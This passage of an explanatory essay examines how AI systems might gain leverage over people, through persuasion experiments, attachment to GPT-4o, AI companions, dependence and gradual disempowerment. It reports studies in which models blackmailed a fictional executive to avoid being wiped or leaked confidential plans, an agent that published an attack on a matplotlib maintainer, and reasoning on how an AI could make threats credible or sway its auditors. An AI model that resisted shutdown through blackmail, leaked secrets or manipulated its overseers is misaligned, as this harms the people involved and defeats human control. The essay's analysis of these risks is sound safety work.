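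They also tried training for persuasion. A second model learned from 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then chose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. Somebody with modest equipment could therefore build a persuasive system without any large company's permission. They might not need to, since commercial models will often argue an assigned position when asked. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which four leading chatbots agreed in every conversation to argue the side they had been given on immigration or the minimum wage.

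The evidence that AI persuades better when it tailors its argument to the individual is weaker than the technique's reputation suggests. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) found that people rated political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, but they were willing to donate only about $2 more out of every $100. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring, which increased persuasion by less than half a point on average.

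In these experiments, the model had little information about each person, usually their initial opinion and perhaps their age and politics. A system with access to ten years of someone's email would have information about their debts, their family and the promotion they didn't get. Those details might help much more with persuasion, but so far there is no good evidence either way.

### Getting people to act

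In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act, which is closer to what an AI seeking help would want. AI models talked to nearly 15,000 British adults, each about one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

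Across 15 combinations of models and instructions, how much the AI changed people's opinions had almost no correlation with how much it increased signing. Giving people lots of information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign, although it still raised signing by 16 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21 points, and letting the AI mix all the techniques raised it by nearly 24.

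This is probably because the two effects worked on different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. It may be much easier for an AI that needs help to find someone who already half wants to help than to convert someone who doesn't.

The last of the debating experiments had a similar result with money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and invited them to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by about 21p, and the fundraisers increased it by about 7p. But the fundraisers were typing, and some of their skill presumably lies in things they couldn't use in a text chat, like eye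 contact and a friendly manner on a doorstep. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate four and a half months later, they could detect no effect from either.

Giving a signature or a few pence is a small sacrifice. No experiment has tested whether an AI can persuade people to do something that might lose them their job, and it would be hard to get ethical approval for one. People hand over their savings to fraudsters they know only through messages, so messages alone can persuade some people to make large sacrifices. But those fraudsters usually approach very large numbers of people, and most never reply.

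### Life outside the experiment

Political scientists have good reasons to doubt that any of these results scale up. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on how people vote at less than one percentage point. Persuasion experiments have long found larger effects than real campaigns produce, partly because researchers pay participants for their attention.

The best test so far supports the sceptics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot app and had 3,160 American voters use it as an ordinary assistant for a month. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an unaltered chatbot,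 and some of these also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The researchers calculated that if each participant had then voted on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed about 21 votes in 100. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion would have changed about one in 100, and the true figure could easily be zero.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to discuss basic income. Velez and colleagues had picked the subject because it connects to jobs, money and technology, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40 per cent never came across the subject. Few people bring up politics with a chatbot. In one week of September 2026, about one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections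 or voting.

The scarcity of persuasive conversations wasn't the whole explanation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many of these conversations as those who gave it few, yet their views moved no further. A couple of sentences about basic income in the middle of a budgeting question evidently persuade less than a long argument, which fits the evidence that chatbots persuade through the volume of argument they present.

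Even though this effort was restrained, users rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They still trusted it about as much as before and used it about as often. A company that pushed harder would probably lose more users. It would also leave evidence, because outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and see whether the answers change.

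Velez and colleagues tested a mild approach that relied only on the chatbot's instructions, with no training for persuasion. Their result is strong evidence against the idea that an assistant could gain much influence by slipping its opinions into millions of ordinary chats. It is weaker evidence about an agent that writes to a particular person about what it wants. Such an agent can raise the subject itself, but it needs the person to reply.

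People discount what they hear from anyone with an interest in the outcome, but apparently not enough to avoid being persuaded. Participants in the open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and rated it as far more biased than a neutral one, but it still changed 21 votes in 100. Participants in Lin's election experiment also knew what the AI was trying to do, according to Nature Asia (2025). Suspicion seems to help more when somebody prompts it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that showing participants a general warning before the conversation gave them some protection. Velez and colleagues cite a study by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, who found that chatbots persuade less when people see them as politically biased.

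Rival messages may be the most important limit on AI persuasion. In nearly all of these experiments, participants hear only one side and answer the question straight away. At home, they would see a news story that contradicted the chatbot or talk to a relative who disagreed with it, and they could ask a different AI. If both sides of an argument have equally good systems, much of AI's advantage over human persuaders cancels out. An AI trying to keep someone convinced would therefore benefit from keeping them away from everyone else.

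### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were furious. Some complained about writing style or disrupted work, but others wrote as if somebody had died. One told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was wearing the skin of their dead friend. Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and OpenAI did.

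OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Only paying customers could choose it, so that figure understates its following, and 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users could still be several hundred thousand people. Thousands of them protested under the slogan "keep4o", but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

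People liked GPT-4o because it was warm and agreeable, a result of how OpenAI had trained it, partly on users' own ratings. In April 2025 the company had to withdraw an update that made the model flatter people excessively. There is no sign that GPT-4o tried to recruit supporters, and an AI that isn't trying to bring anything about has influence but no leverage. Any pressure on OpenAI came from customers who could cancel their subscriptions.

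Even so, a model with no plan acquired defenders who got a large company to reverse a decision in a day. An AI that set out to win such people might do better. Here, their loyalty had a modest effect, delaying the model's shutdown by about six months and failing once they made up a small enough part of the company's business. Whether supporters like these could obstruct a shutdown that mattered more is a question about loss of control.

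### AI companions

Surveys suggest that attachment to AI is common enough among young people to matter. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries for a study published in November 2026. Of those surveyed, 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026).

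Other surveys give a similar impression, though they ask different questions. The Christian youth organisation Young Life found that more than a third of young people in 11 countries had an AI companion, and most of those who had one said they could open up to it more easily than to some friends or family members (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). CHC, a Californian children's mental health organisation, reports Common Sense Media figures showing that 72 per cent of teenagers had tried an AI companion. About a third of the users had chosen to discuss something serious with it instead of with a person.

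People can confide in an AI companion without being loyal to it. About 93 per cent of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries they most often gave their AI companion a middling rating. Almost half of Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship highly, compared with 12 per cent in Poland. None of these surveys included questions about what people would do for their companion, or whether they would take its side against a parent. Companions clearly do obtain information, which an AI could use to threaten someone with exposure.

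Gallup also found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. This could mean that AI makes people lonely, that lonely people turn to AI, or that something else explains both, and Gallup says its data can't show which. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about cause. The researchers asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, chosen at random. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people. They were still less lonely two weeks after they went back to using AI.

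Most of these people (84 per cent) said they used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company. During the break, they asked other people questions they would otherwise have asked the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues didn't study persuasion, but their result is relevant to it. Many of the rival messages come from friends and coworkers, so someone who asks an AI everything may hear fewer people disagree with it.

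### Does an AI need a crowd?

An AI that wanted to win an election or change public opinion would need to persuade a very large number of people, and the evidence suggests this would be hard to do quietly. A shift of one vote in 100 could decide a close race, but to cause one, the AI would have to be the assistant that much of the country uses, and it would be competing with everyone else trying to influence voters.

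Many other aims need only one person. Suppose nine people each have an independent 20 per cent chance of agreeing to an AI's request (the figure is invented). If the AI needs any one of them, say to lend it a password, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8^9, or about 87 per cent. If they are a committee and the AI needs five votes, its chance is about 2 per cent. The AI is equally persuasive in both cases, but it is much more likely to succeed when a single person can give it what it wants.

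The same calculation explains why averages can mislead. Liu and colleagues found that some quiz takers followed Claude on one question in ten and others on every question. Some of that spread is luck, since each quiz was short, but some people are surely easier to persuade than others. An AI that talks to thousands of people can look for those who are. But it can't choose who has the password, and the people who guard important systems may be more sceptical than most.

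In 2002, Yudkowsky tested the idea by playing an AI locked in a computer. Two volunteers, each certain that no argument could work, played its guard in separate text conversations of at least two hours. Both agreed to let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums and won one. He has never released the conversations, and the guards knew that nothing dangerous would get out, so the games show only that some confident people overestimate their resistance.

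In 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing a chatbot called LaMDA, became convinced that it was a person. He found it a lawyer, gave documents to a US senator's office and told the newspapers. LaMDA was far weaker than current models and had no plan to recruit him, yet one of the people checking it took its side. LaMDA gained nothing from his efforts, and Google suspended and then dismissed him.

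Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related worry, that a misaligned AI might persuade the people whose job is to audit it. The limits that protect the public are weaker here. Auditors have to read what the AI says about its own behaviour, so it doesn't need to wait for the subject to come up, and a long answer full of plausible technical detail is what they asked for. But auditors are expected to be suspicious, and they can check many of the claims against records that the AI didn't write. The participants in the persuasion experiments were all members of the public, who had no such records and little reason to look for them.

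## Could an AI coerce people with secrets or damage to their reputation?

If an AI can't pay or persuade someone, it may still get them to comply by threatening to reveal an affair or a hidden mistake. The threat takes only a message, as a threat to sue does, but carrying it out doesn't require a court, lawyer or filing fee.

### What makes a threat of exposure work

For blackmail to work, the blackmailer must have damaging material or be able to make some up. The target must also believe the blackmailer will release it if they refuse and keep quiet if they comply.

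An AI could easily obtain material to threaten someone with. A person who wanted to blackmail a manager would have to find a secret first, whereas an AI that sorts a company's email may come across several while doing its job. An AI could also invent damaging material, which requires no access to private information. The target would know it was false but might fear that colleagues would believe it. As people get used to convincing fakes, however, they may also start to doubt real evidence, which would weaken both kinds of threat.

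An AI's ability to copy itself makes its threat to release a secret more believable. Police can arrest a human blackmailer, but shutting down one copy of an AI doesn't stop another from publishing. The target might still suspect a bluff, because publishing the secret would end the AI's hold over them, though an AI that plans to threaten other people has more reason to follow through.

If the AI has copies of itself, the last condition is harder to meet, because the target can't check that every copy has deleted the material. Suppose ten copies hold a secret and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of letting it out even if the target pays. The chance that all ten keep it is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so someone who would pay $10,000 for certain silence should pay no more than about $3,500. Copies of one system may all behave alike, which would bring the chance of silence closer to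 90 per cent, but the target can't know whether they will. Payment gives even less assurance when the material is invented, because the AI can always invent more.

### The executive's affair

The best-known evidence on whether AI systems would try blackmail is *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Anthropic published in June 2025. It tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. The law professor Peter Salib describes the set-up in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025). Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company, able to read the company's messages and send its own. In the main version, its instructions gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It then found emails revealing that an executive named Kyle planned to wipe it at 5pm and replace it with a system that had different goals, and others revealing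 that Kyle was having an affair.

Nothing in the instructions suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 tried it in 96 per cent of runs. Salib gives rates of 79 to 96 per cent for five leading models from five companies, while VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* gives 65 to 96 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario. In an adapted version, o3 blackmailed Kyle in only 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent.

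One of Claude's messages to Kyle ended with "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." This is competent blackmail, with a threat, a demand and a promise. In other runs, Claude simply told Kyle's wife, and Google's Gemini sent the evidence to all the staff. These disclosures hurt Kyle but gave him no reason to cancel the wipe.

The researchers then removed the possible motives one at a time. Models still blackmailed Kyle at high rates when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would share their aims. In one run, Claude Opus 4 reasoned that it couldn't verify Kyle's assurances about the new system's priorities.

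In another scenario, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal, and a competitor asked for confidential plans. The scenario made clear that the model would not be replaced for refusing. All 16 models leaked the plans in some runs, from 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99 or 100 per cent for several others. In control runs with neither a goal conflict nor a threat to the model, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked a document once.

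The models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong. One called it "an ethical gray area" but went ahead because it put its goal first. Written reasoning may not show why a model acted as it did, but the controls make random error an unlikely explanation.

In a further test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. According to the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the model blackmailed Kyle in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. Salib infers that models may behave worse in real use than in tests. That may be right, but the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways. The result counts against the idea that the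 model blackmailed Kyle only because it had recognised the story as fiction and was playing along.

### Was the model cornered?

Lynch said it took hundreds of rewritten prompts to get Claude to blackmail anyone. The researchers made the chief executive unreachable, had other employees try and fail to change Kyle's mind, and set a deadline, each of which ruled out a gentler option. A pseudonymous writer on language models, nostalgebraist, called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious". On this view, the model recognises a contrived story and writes the obvious next scene.

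Other critics question the researchers' motives. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) argues that safety researchers set out to find dangerous autonomy, and that this autonomy disappears once readers see the exact instructions. A member of Anthropic's alignment team gave these critics some support by saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to produce "results that are visceral enough to land with people". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the remark on his blog.

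Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the scenarios were unrealistic, but that the aim was to show that such situations exist at all. Anthropic had trained Claude not to do things like this, yet it did them without anyone telling it to. The company doesn't want Claude to blackmail people even in contrived situations. Lynch added that prompts tuned for one Claude model worked unchanged on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, so the behaviour wasn't specific to Claude.

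The most useful response came from nostalgebraist, who rewrote the scenario to resemble an ordinary switch from one company's model to another's. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in only one of 30 runs, 20 of which included an affair. But it resisted the change in about half of them, often by leaking the affair to other employees or inventing technical problems, which nostalgebraist found more alarming than the original result.

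Much of the resistance depended on one sentence that told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When nostalgebraist removed that sentence from one of the new versions, the model didn't resist in any of the ten runs. The original scenario still produced blackmail without the sentence. Explicit blackmail therefore seems to have needed a fairly extreme situation, but a model with a secret and a motive could misuse the secret in a much more ordinary situation.

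### What later models do

Anthropic later traced the behaviour to a gap in the model's training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. When the model acted as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that misbehave. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

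The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour across blackmail and two related tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas worked just as well.

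Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic-misalignment test, according to The Next Web (2026). But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like those in the test, so their scores are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which scored zero without that training. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover, and their results apply only to Claude.

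Models still expose secrets in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his start-up and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the model helped him hide it. In another, it passed details from his files to a lawyer and, after he had told it to stop, secretly warned investors. As with Kyle's wife, the model revealed the secret without trying to bargain with it. The researchers were looking for failures, so these runs don't show how often this would happen in real use.

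### An attack on a real person

In 2025, Lynch attributed the lack of real cases to companies giving agents few permissions. Many agents could read email but not send it, or needed a person to approve each action. By early 2026, hobbyists were using software called OpenClaw to run agents with far more freedom.

In February 2026 one of these agents, MJ Rathbun, submitted a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires a human to be involved in any new code, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent researched him and published an attack of about 1,100 words that accused him of "gatekeeping" and got some facts wrong. It then linked to the attack under its rejected code and wrote "Judge the code, not the coder", as Willison reported.

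Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the change. If so, it did this badly, because it published its material first and offered him nothing for giving in, so this was public pressure rather than blackmail. The agent also needed no secrets, since its material consisted of public information and the agent's own mistakes.

The attack had some effect. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally when people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotes that an AI had invented and attributed to him, and had to retract the article. But matplotlib never accepted the code. The maintainers decided the improvement was too unreliable to be worth having, regardless of who had written it.

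Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He knew that his attacker was an AI, so he didn't fear that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He had removed his personal details from commercial databases, and he had time to write his own account the same day. He thinks this worked, but adds that "the next thousand people won't be ready".

### How much did the operator do?

Soon after the attack, the Internet Governance Project asked whether somebody had told the agent to react angrily, and whether the incident might be a laboratory experiment. The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. Shambaugh included their statement in a later post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) republished.

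The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs and blog about its work, then mostly left it alone. Their messages were often as short as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. When the agent reported that people were unhappy, the operator told it to act more professionally but kept it running for six days after the attack.

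The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, not to back down, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not backing down first appeared. The Internet Governance Project was right that the instructions mattered, because they could easily lead to a quarrel. But the file contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training.

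Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human posed as an AI. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours, according to records, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is equally consistent with an agent acting alone and one following orders, because the operator could have sent a message at any time. Nobody outside has seen the operator's messages. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) still lists the operator and the underlying model as unidentified. Shambaugh's odds seem reasonable, and they leave a one in four chance that a person directed, approved or wrote the attack.

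### What would a real Kyle do?

Several models in 2025 were willing to threaten someone when cornered, and an agent in 2026 probably attacked a real person's reputation without orders. These cases leave open whether such threats would succeed. Anthropic's study counted the threats that models sent, and no human played Kyle, the target.

In real life, Kyle could confess to his wife or show the email to the company's security staff, which would give them a strong reason to wipe the system early. Even if he gave in and cancelled the five o'clock wipe, he could order another one the next morning from a computer the AI couldn't see. To stay switched on, the AI would need its threat to keep working every day, while a threat made to get a password would only have to work once.

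Criminals regularly get money from strangers, many of them teenagers, by threatening to publish intimate pictures. The victims tend to be frightened, ashamed and unwilling to tell anyone. In 2009, by contrast, the American talk-show host David Letterman went to the authorities when a television producer demanded $2 million to keep quiet about his affairs with staff. Letterman then told his audience about the affairs himself, and the producer went to jail. An AI might be harder to catch, but it too would have lost its leverage once Letterman made the affairs public.

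An AI with access to many people's secrets could try to blackmail them all at once, as a Finnish hacker did in 2020. He had stolen records from Vastaamo, a psychotherapy company, and emailed thousands of its patients to demand €200 each in bitcoin. Around the same time, he accidentally put the whole database online, so paying could no longer keep anyone's records private. Few patients are known to have paid. More than 20,000 people went to the police, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to over six years in prison.

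## What leverage does an AI gain when people depend on it?

In Anthropic's experiment, an executive named Kyle could wipe the AI at five o'clock and the company would still run normally the next morning. If the company had needed the AI to pay its staff and answer its customers, he might have cancelled the wipe even without a threat to reveal his affair.

An AI that people depend on has leverage over them even if it never makes a threat. The harder it is to replace, the more people will concede to keep it, such as by paying a higher price, sharing more of their data or asking fewer questions about its mistakes. This dependence can develop without anyone intending it. Payroll software has no aims, so the company that sells it holds the leverage. A misaligned AI in the same position could gain that leverage for itself by doing its job well for a few years. Emotional attachment can have a similar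 effect, as with GPT-4o, but practical dependence also gives an AI leverage over people who feel no attachment to it.

### How dependence builds up

An organisation usually adopts AI for good reasons, and at first it can easily reverse the decision. If the AI takes over drafting letters, for example, the people who used to draft them still work there.

People who know how to do the work without the AI eventually leave or forget. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job, taking over when the machine fails, but deprives them of the practice they need for it. *AI Debris* (2026) applies her point to organisations that remove an AI system and expect the old skills to return by themselves. It cites research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues on accountants who had to relearn work after their firm dropped the program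 that had been doing it for them, which managed fixed assets such as buildings and machinery.

Leaving also gets harder with time. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models lost skill as a switching cost, meaning the money, time or effort needed to change from one way of doing things to another. Switching costs usually come from adopting something new, which may require equipment or training. In the model, adopting AI is free, but going back means relearning what one has forgotten, which takes longer the longer one has used the AI. Experts start using AI when it lets them earn more than they could without it. When it no longer does, not all of them go back right away, because those who try may give up and return to the AI before they have relearned enough. A temporary advantage, such as a low introductory price, can therefore trap a whole profession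 if it lasts long enough, and this takes less time when the skill fades faster.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a different model, with gloomier results. It assumes that people learn in proportion to what they already know, so a group that has lost nearly all of its skill recovers extremely slowly. In the model, a perfectly reliable AI does the most damage because nobody gets any practice. In one case with a highly capable AI, doing a fifth of tasks without it, or one day in a five-day week, preserved 92 per cent more skill. These figures come from equations, not observations of workers. An organisation can often hire somebody who never lost the skill, so the loss would be close to irreversible only if nearly everyone had lost it.

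People make plans that assume an AI will stay available. A clinic that saw 40 patients a day may book 70 once the AI writes its notes, and it then can't stop using the AI without turning away 30 patients a day.

Horizon, an accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in 1999, is an extreme example from before the current wave of AI. Its faults made money appear to be missing from local branches, and the Post Office believed the software over the people who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 of these people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. A High Court judge found in 2019 that the system had serious bugs, but the Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run it in 2025 because its attempts to build a replacement kept running late.

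### Should the hospital switch it off?

A network of 12 hospitals might use an AI to allocate beds, order drugs and schedule operations. If an engineer discovered that the AI had been altering its own activity records, the cause could be a harmless fault, or the AI could be hiding something. The managers would have to decide whether to switch it off while they found out.

Let *p* be the chance that the system is dangerous, *H* the harm it will do if it is dangerous and stays on, and *E* the harm from doing without it. Switching it off makes sense when *pH* is greater than *E*, which means when *p* is greater than *E*/*H*.

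Suppose *H* is $200 million (all these figures are invented). In the first year, the old schedulers are still employed and *E* is only $10 million, so the managers should switch the system off if they think the chance of danger is above 5 per cent. Five years later, the schedulers have gone, *E* is $120 million, and the threshold is 60 per cent. If the engineer's discovery suggests a 30 per cent chance of danger, the managers should switch the system off in the first year but leave it on in the sixth, so the AI has gained a great deal of protection without asking for it.

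The potential harm would probably grow too, since a system that runs more of the hospital can do more damage. If *H* tripled to $600 million, the threshold would be 20 per cent, still four times its starting value.

Real managers might wait even longer than this calculation suggests. If they switch the system off, they'll have to cancel operations that afternoon and everyone will know who gave the order, whereas nothing might go wrong if they leave it on. They could easily keep asking for one more investigation while the system keeps running.

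Hospitals can switch off important systems when they have to. In May 2021, after criminals attacked its computers, Ireland's public health service shut down all its IT systems. Staff went back to pen and paper, many patients lost their appointments, and full recovery took about four months. But the attack was obvious, and staff still knew how to treat patients without the computers. The decision to shut down would have been much harder if the only sign of trouble had been an odd activity record and nobody had remembered how to allocate beds.

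### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to extend this argument to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose control over their future even if AI improves slowly and no AI ever tries to seize power.

On their account, people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and also just by being needed. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to manage without it.

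Companies need workers and customers. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy. People can buy coffee because thousands of strangers benefit from growing, shipping and brewing it, and they have the money mainly because someone else needs their work. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people want.

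Competition would push companies to depend on AI even if their managers disliked it, because a firm that has a person check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Students would also have less reason to spend years learning a job that AI may soon do, so fewer people would be able to take the work back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people would first compete with teams of humans and AI, and later with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, more and more work may reflect values that the people in them don't share.

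States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped persuade governments to build schools and extend political rights. They point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also listen to its citizens less. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because Norway has produced oil since 1971 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, though it also taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work.

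Culture has depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually has too few left to spread it, which has limited how harmful ideologies can become. AI systems that write, recommend and learn from one another's work could spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted its outbursts online, later models were trained on those posts, and even models from other companies would readily imitate Sydney. This did little harm. The argument about culture is the most speculative of the three, because people would still choose much of what they read and watch.

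In a mild outcome, people could get richer while their share of influence shrinks. In a severe one, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

In either version, the main change is that people lose leverage. A nurse can threaten to resign and a taxpayer can threaten to move abroad, but these threats mean little to an employer or government that no longer needs their work or taxes. This can happen without any AI gaining leverage, though a misaligned AI that sought leverage would meet less resistance.

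### Would the three keep one another in check?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between markets, governments and public opinion can spread problems as easily as correct them. Governments regulate markets, and public opinion restrains governments, but companies can also use their money to influence laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. AI companies could likewise spend their profits on lobbying for laws that favour automation, which would increase their profits and pay for more lobbying.

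Even a successful correction can make people more dependent on something else. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now rely on the government for their living, while the government no longer relies on their taxes. This gives the government leverage over them and one less reason to listen to them. Giving voters more direct power over the government might help, but it would also make policy more vulnerable to whatever shapes voters' opinions.

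In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, asks why, if the three systems reinforce one another and currently serve people fairly well, they wouldn't keep one another that way. One of the *Gradual Disempowerment* co-authors answered that the process could easily go in the other direction. That is a fair answer, but it means feedback alone can't show that things will get worse. The argument also needs an initial loss of influence, so it depends heavily on what happens when people stop earning wages.

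### Could everyone live like a retiree?

Retired people do no paid work, but they have savings, pensions and votes, and politicians are reluctant to upset them. Perhaps everyone could live that way.

Davidson argues that people would still own the companies and data centres, so if AIs earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If AIs did earn wages, competition between copies would keep those wages too low for them to save much. If that failed, governments could tax AIs' earnings at more than 50 per cent and give people the money. Arbel and colleagues note that people would also keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

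Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone else, answering on Kulveit's behalf, observed that a worker who loses his savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Owning the right things is also hard while the economy is changing quickly. At the time, most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, though Anthropic has since gone public.

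History offers some examples of owners who lost out. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, another co-author, described the English aristocrats who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, which still collects money in the name of the king, though he has almost no say in how the government spends it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that voters would similarly keep their formal rights while automated processes made the important decisions.

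One reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I was executed, and James II lost his throne after defying Parliament. This looks more like a violent takeover, which later kings learned from. The aristocrats are a better example of gradual decline, but they remained rich by most people's standards, so they illustrate the milder version of disempowerment.

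The comparison with retirees has its own weakness. Working people support pensions partly because they expect to need one, and governments need those workers. A society made up entirely of retirees would have no workers to stand up for it, though it wouldn't be defenceless. Its members could still vote, and people in government would still have parents and friends and want to be re-elected.

On balance, Davidson's reply is strong against the claim that *everyone* would lose power, but it gives people who own nothing little reason to think they would keep theirs. According to the World Inequality Report, the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth. Davidson expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that a future in which AI does what people want but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration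 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

He also thinks people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged, with better information and help from AI. They would certainly know more by then, but as in the hospital, they might also lose much more by acting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost any realistic way to regain their influence. A society could recover from a bad position if it acted before it had too much to lose by doing so.

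### Rulers who no longer need anyone

Davidson is more worried about people who would use AI to take power. He, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe that danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

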